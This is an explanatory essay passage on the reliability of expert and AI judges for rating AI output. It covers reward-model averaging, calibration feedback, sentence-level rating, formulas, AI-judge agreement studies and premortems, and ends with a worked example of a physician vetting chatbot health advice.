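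One success doesn't establish how reliable the testers are. OpenAI didn't report how often they had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, they will be right about some of the bad ones by chance. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that unreleased models are often strange in ways that are hard to identify, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. Hindsight may also have influenced OpenAI's account, since a vague complaint about tone looks more perceptive once the outcome is known. Recording the testers' warnings before each release would show how much weight to give their next warning.

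OpenAI has since said it will block releases because of such impressions from testers, even when A/B tests look good. That seems reasonable for problems that users' ratings tend to hide. It would make less sense if the testers claimed to know which version people would use more, because the A/B test measures that directly.

### Averaging experts who disagree

OpenAI's testers and users were answering different questions, and their answers differed. Experts whose preferences are used to train a reward model may also be answering different questions, and developers usually combine their answers into one number. Averaging works well if the experts apply the same standard and make unrelated mistakes, because many of the mistakes cancel out. If they apply different standards, the average can favor an output that none of them would have chosen.

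Suppose two experts score three replies to a user in distress. One thinks a chatbot should comfort people, and the other thinks it should only refer them to a professional.

| Reply | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user at length | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Only refers the user to a professional | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Offers one kind sentence, then a referral | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

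A model trained on the average will learn to give the third reply. That reply may be a sensible compromise, or it may be worse for the user than either alternative, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Training on average scores can also teach a model to follow one expert's rule completely. In the mental health study, one psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI system, and another did not require this. If adding the reminder raises the first psychiatrist's score from 2 to 5 and leaves the second's at 4, the average rises from 3 to 4.5, so the model will learn to add the reminder every time.

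A model trained on comparisons tends to give mostly the reply that the majority prefers, even when the majority is small. If 60 of 100 experts prefer a referral to comfort, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the referral's score 0.41 points higher. The gap would be the same if all 100 experts were unsure and leaned slightly toward the referral. If the language model originally gave the two replies equally often, training with β = 5 would make it choose the referral 88 percent of the time and comfort, which 40 experts preferred, only 12 percent of the time.

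A few experts can have a large effect on a model. Jafari and colleagues, who ran the mental health study, cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialized task. They also cite a review that found most major papers on RLHF don't report how much their judges agreed, so readers often can't tell whether the labels reflect one standard or several.

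Averaging the scores of more experts can hide their disagreement. The scores for boundaries had a reliability of 0.09 for a single psychiatrist and 0.22 for the average of all three. By the standard formula, the average of 30 psychiatrists with the same mix of views would reach about 0.74, which researchers usually consider good. But the 30 would disagree with one another as much as the three did. The higher reliability would mean only that another 30 with the same mix of views would produce nearly the same average.

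## What to do when a condition is not met

The remedy has to suit the problem. Averaging the judgments of 30 psychiatrists instead of three, for example, reduces random error but doesn't teach any of them whether their advice works. An expert who never learns how her cases ended needs to be told the outcomes. One asked too broad a question needs a narrower question, and one asked to predict something nearly unpredictable may need to let a formula make the prediction.

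### Supplying the missing feedback

If the situation contains valid cues but the expert has had no chance to learn them, someone can collect the outcomes and show them to her. A hospital could record a nurse's predictions about which patients will be readmitted, then send her a monthly list of what happened to every patient she assessed, including those she didn't expect to return.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested intensive feedback in *Training for Calibration* (1980). In each of 11 sessions, people stated how sure they were of 200 answers and then got detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback. However, the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Feedback should therefore concern the exact judgment the expert will make, though better calibration is only part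 of skill.

One way to test an expert's rejections is to accept some of the rejected cases at random. For example, the manager who hired 20 of 100 applicants saw 16 succeed. His company could also hire ten of the 80 he rejected, chosen at random. If about eight of those succeed, the same rate as among those he hired, his choices probably added little. The drawback is that the company may hire some weaker employees this way.

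A hospital should not choose at random which patients to send home when a nurse thinks they are too ill to leave. It can instead train her on old cases, as the program for neonatal nurses did, or give her seeded cases and tell her the answers afterwards. Once she has seen the answers, the hospital needs new cases to test her.

### Splitting a broad judgment

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they judge an answer in parts. The study used 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers: one by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, three to each answer. They rated each answer once as a whole and once by judging up to six of its sentences separately.

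The agreement figures are a version of kappa. The costs follow from the physicians' pay of $25 an hour.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Cost per physician per answer | $1.66 | $3.19 |

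Physicians can often tell whether a sentence is correct without reading the rest of the answer, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Risks are difficult to judge whether physicians rate sentences or whole answers, because they have to notice that a warning is missing. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, agreement on risks was only 0.27, hardly better than when physicians rated whole answers. The researchers suggest trying a checklist of risks.

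Splitting the answers into sentences also changed which ones looked correct. Raters gave the physician-written answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when judging them whole and 0.99 when judging them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the AI answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters had confused length with correctness. If so, this is attribute substitution, and judging one sentence at a time made that substitution harder. The physician raters were about equally confident in both kinds of rating, so their confidence did not reflect the difference.

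The kappa of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because this version of kappa is calculated as if people who guess would use each of the three possible ratings equally often, and the physicians rated nearly every sentence as correct. Two people who each approved a random 96 percent of sentences would agree 92 percent of the time and get a kappa of 0.88. The study therefore shows that the physicians gave the same verdicts, but not that they could find a wrong sentence. Testing that would require answers with planted errors.

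Judging three sentences per answer takes about as long as judging the whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from judging six. This saves money when a company compares two chatbots. It is a bad way to approve a single answer, because if one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random three will miss it five times out of eight. Sentence ratings can also miss errors that appear only when sentences are read together, such as two doses that are each safe but not on the same day.

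### When analysis makes judgment worse

Judgments other than relevance can also suffer when people take them apart. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Their choices matched expert opinion less well if they analyzed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course. The latter is more worrying for anyone who uses rubrics, since rubrics also have people score every attribute.

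These students were not experts, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) say that thinking about reasons is particularly likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject. A trained taster who already has words for acidity and texture may judge just as well when using them.

A study of highway engineers is a closer match. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1987), in *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*, compared the engineers' intuition with their own analysis, whereas most earlier research had compared intuition with someone else's formula. Their technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), gives the details. Twenty-one engineers judged the attractiveness, safety and traffic capacity of 40 Colorado highways, first from film of the road, then from bar graphs of its features, and finally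 by writing a formula. The researchers compared the results with the opinions of 91 citizens, accident records and a standard capacity calculation.

Hammond's team expected intuition to do best on attractiveness and analysis on capacity. Engineers tended to be more accurate when their way of thinking suited the task, but the effect was modest (mismatch correlated with accuracy at about −0.37 on average). Even on attractiveness, the formula did best for 18 of the 21 engineers.

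On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better with the film or the graphs than with their formula, as did 11 of 21 on safety. So analysis isn't always better. But these counts don't show that it is worse, because the formula was compared with two other methods. If all three were equally good, at least one of the others would beat the formula for about two-thirds of the engineers, or 13 or 14 per task. However, the order of the methods may have favored the formulas, since every engineer wrote them last, after practicing on the same roads.

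The formulas sometimes failed badly. One engineer meant to give minor features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, and his safety formula correlated only 0.07 with the accident rate. Another added an extra minus sign, so his capacity formula tended to rank the roads backwards. Correcting that and one smaller slip raised its accuracy from −0.57 to 0.88 and took him from worst in the group to best. People who judge a road by looking at it don't make this kind of mistake, so anyone who replaces an impression with a calculation should first test the calculation on a few cases with known answers.

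Some judgments have no obvious parts to calculate with. *When should I trust my gut?* (Dane, Rockmann and Pratt, 2012) tested two such judgments, one about basketball and one about whether designer handbags were genuine. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the field well. Boston College, where Pratt works, summarizes the advice as trusting your gut when you know the field in depth and are making a broad evaluation that doesn't involve a set of smaller decisions. But Pretz's *Intuition versus analysis* found nearly the opposite when undergraduates solved problems of college life. Analysis suited the more experienced students, while intuition suited the novices. College problems are probably easier to break into parts than the question of whether a handbag is genuine.

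In Shanteau's table, experts do better on tasks that can be broken into parts. This is consistent with the handbag result, because Shanteau compared tasks, while Dane and colleagues compared ways of doing one task. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time by analysis and 80 percent by intuition on a task that can be broken into parts. On a task that is hard to break into parts, she might be right 55 percent of the time by analysis and 65 percent by intuition. She does better on the first task whichever method she uses, as Shanteau would expect, and intuition is her better method on the second.

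An organization should split a judgment into parts if each part has its own right answer, and otherwise leave it whole. If it isn't sure, it can have the expert judge some seeded cases, whose answers are already known, both whole and in parts, and keep the more accurate method.

### Using a simple formula consistently

When cues predict the outcome only weakly, neither feedback nor splitting will help much. Kahneman and Klein explain that formulas do better than people in such situations because statistical analysis can find weak cues that people overlook, and a formula uses those cues the same way every time.

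A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg shows that consistency alone can make judgments more accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients, whom others had diagnosed independently, was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated the clinician's own use of the 11 test scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a formula uses no information that the clinician lacks. It also copies the clinician's mistaken weights and can't create cues, so the gain may be small, as it was for the estate agent's ten-year forecasts.

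Klein has five requirements for a formula, and Kahneman also accepts them. The table applies them to a company that wants to predict which users of its health chatbot need a call from a nurse.

| Requirement | The chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the list of variables | It knows users' ages, symptoms and medicines, but perhaps not who lives alone |
| A criterion it can measure reliably | It can count emergency visits within a week, but "was helped" is too vague |
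| A body of similar cases | It needs past users whose outcomes somebody recorded |
| Enough benefit to justify the cost | A formula may pay for 100,000 users but not for 50 |
| Conditions that will not soon change | A new version of the chatbot may give different advice and make the old data useless |

The last requirement is a serious obstacle for judging AI output, since developers replace models every few months. Even when a formula meets all five requirements, Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep supervising it and watching for changes in its environment. This is hard because operators become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency called automation bias. Planting an occasional wrong output would show whether the supervisor is still paying attention.

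Formulas also outperform people at the other extreme, where the environment is almost perfectly predictable and the main danger is a lapse of attention. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an automatic train at an airport.

### Can AI judges replace experts?

AI judges are cheap and can apply a rubric to thousands of outputs without tiring, so companies often use several and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is, using 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages about health, money and everyday life. Three people and five AI models rated each answer. The table gives the average correlations between individual raters.

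| What they rated | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On language and made-up content, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. They seem to share a standard different from people's. On checkable requirements, their agreement with people was 88 percent as high as agreement among people, though this figure comes from a single rubric.

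A larger set of AI judges also compared pairs of health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.445 with one another and only 0.128 with people. The data don't include how well the people agreed among themselves, so some of that gap may come from inconsistent human labels.

Adding more AI judges helps up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely AI judges agreed with the average of two people, and compared that with how closely a third person agreed. For language, their results convert to correlations of about 0.25 for one AI judge, 0.38 for the average of five and 0.43 for the third person. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. On made-up content, five AI judges came close to the third person (0.41 against 0.44), so an AI panel may be a tolerable substitute for one extra rater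 there. On checkable requirements, five AI judges did better than the third person.

All these figures use human judgment as the standard. That makes sense for judging whether a sentence sounds natural to Tamil speakers, but when an AI judge and people disagree about whether a fact was invented, the AI judge may be right. A company should therefore test both the AI judge and people on factual claims already known to be true or false.

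Bologna and colleagues report a more favorable result for English health answers. GPT-4o agreed with physicians about correctness and relevance roughly as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But the researchers compared GPT-4o with the physicians' average rating, which is easier to match than a single physician's rating. Almost all the answers were also correct, so an AI judge that approved every answer would have done well too.

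AI judges are therefore most useful for items that someone could check anyway, once the judges have passed a test on seeded cases. For other items, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend showing the AI judge some examples that people have rated instead of adding more judges. In their health test, this raised one small model's correlation with human ratings to 0.18, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5, but 0.18 is still far too low for the model to replace human raters.

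### When somebody has to decide anyway

Some decisions can't wait for outcomes and don't suit a formula. For these, Kahneman and Klein both recommend a premortem, which takes a few minutes. Klein devised the method to find weaknesses in a plan.

1. The team describes its plan.
2. Everyone imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster.
3. Each person spends two minutes writing down all the reasons why it failed.
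4. A facilitator goes around the table collecting the reasons, starting with the leader.

People usually stop voicing doubts once an organization has committed to a plan. A premortem requires the team to find fault with the plan, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein base the method on research from 1989 in which people thought of more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain. But more criticisms don't necessarily lead to a better decision. A team could list many ways to fail without knowing how likely each one is or fixing any of them.

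*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommends that people assess the parts of a decision separately, make their judgments before they hear anyone else's, and leave the overall judgment until the end.

One reason to collect estimates independently is that averaging then removes more of the error. If four people's errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone heard the boss speak first, averaging reduces the typical error by only about a fifth.

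The best-known evidence for delaying intuitive judgment comes from the Israeli army, where Kahneman redesigned the interview for new recruits. As he tells it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, interviewers had previously formed a general impression of each recruit. He told them to ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well.

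Kahneman's result shows that intuition can be useful after a structured interview, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delaying intuition, because the questions changed at the same time. It also seems to conflict with the finding that students chose worse courses after rating every attribute. One difference is that Kahneman had picked six traits he thought relevant, whereas the students had to consider everything. It is probably safer to rate a few attributes that matter than to rate them all.

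### A physician rates AI health advice

Suppose a company's chatbot answers patients' questions, and a physician decides which answers it may send. A woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen relieves back pain, tells her to take it with food and gives the correct maximum dose. The physician immediately thinks this is a good answer.

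"Good" covers at least four judgments here: whether each statement is true, whether the answer addresses the question, whether it leaves out a needed warning, and whether the woman will be better off for reading it. The cues for the first two are on the screen. To judge the third, the physician also has to know what the answer should include. The fourth depends on things the physician can't see, such as how well the woman's kidneys work and how many tablets she will actually take.

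Her feedback is just as uneven. Pharmacists have phoned her for years about risky prescriptions, so she has had some chance to learn about drug combinations. But those prescriptions were for her own patients, whom she could question, and she never hears what happens to the chatbot's users.

The company then tests her with 60 planted answers. Twenty contain a false statement, 20 lack an important warning and 20 are sound. She catches 18 of the false statements but only 10 of the missing warnings, and objects to two of the sound answers. She feels equally sure throughout. The ibuprofen answer is like the ones she misses. Everything in it is true, but it doesn't warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, can damage the kidneys.

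To fix this, the company gives her a checklist for looking up every drug in the answer against the patient's other drugs and conditions. More confidence wouldn't help, nor would more colleagues with the same habit. She still judges relevance from the whole answer and gives her overall verdict last. She then catches 17 of 20 new answers with missing warnings and, as before, objects to two of 20 sound ones.

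Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 answers a week, of which 50 lack a needed warning and the rest are sound. She would let about 25 of the 50 through if she relied on her impression, but only seven or eight if she used the checklist. With the checklist she would also stop about 95 sound answers, so fewer than a third of the answers she stopped would lack a warning. A second physician should review the stopped answers without seeing her verdict. An AI judge could do the drug lookups if it passes a test on the same planted cases.

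None of this shows whether patients benefit, and a formula can't predict that yet because nobody has recorded any outcomes. The company could start by phoning 300 randomly chosen users a week after they got their answers. Even if none of them had come to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1 in 100.

Before the launch, the team holds a premortem. The most common reason given for the imagined failure is that a patient followed otherwise correct advice that was dangerous with her other medicine. Most of the warnings the physician still misses also involve drug combinations. The company therefore sends the ibuprofen question, and all others about combining drugs, to a pharmacist. It lets the chatbot answer other questions for a three-month trial, with the checklist and the phone calls in place, and does not claim that the chatbot's advice improves anyone's health.
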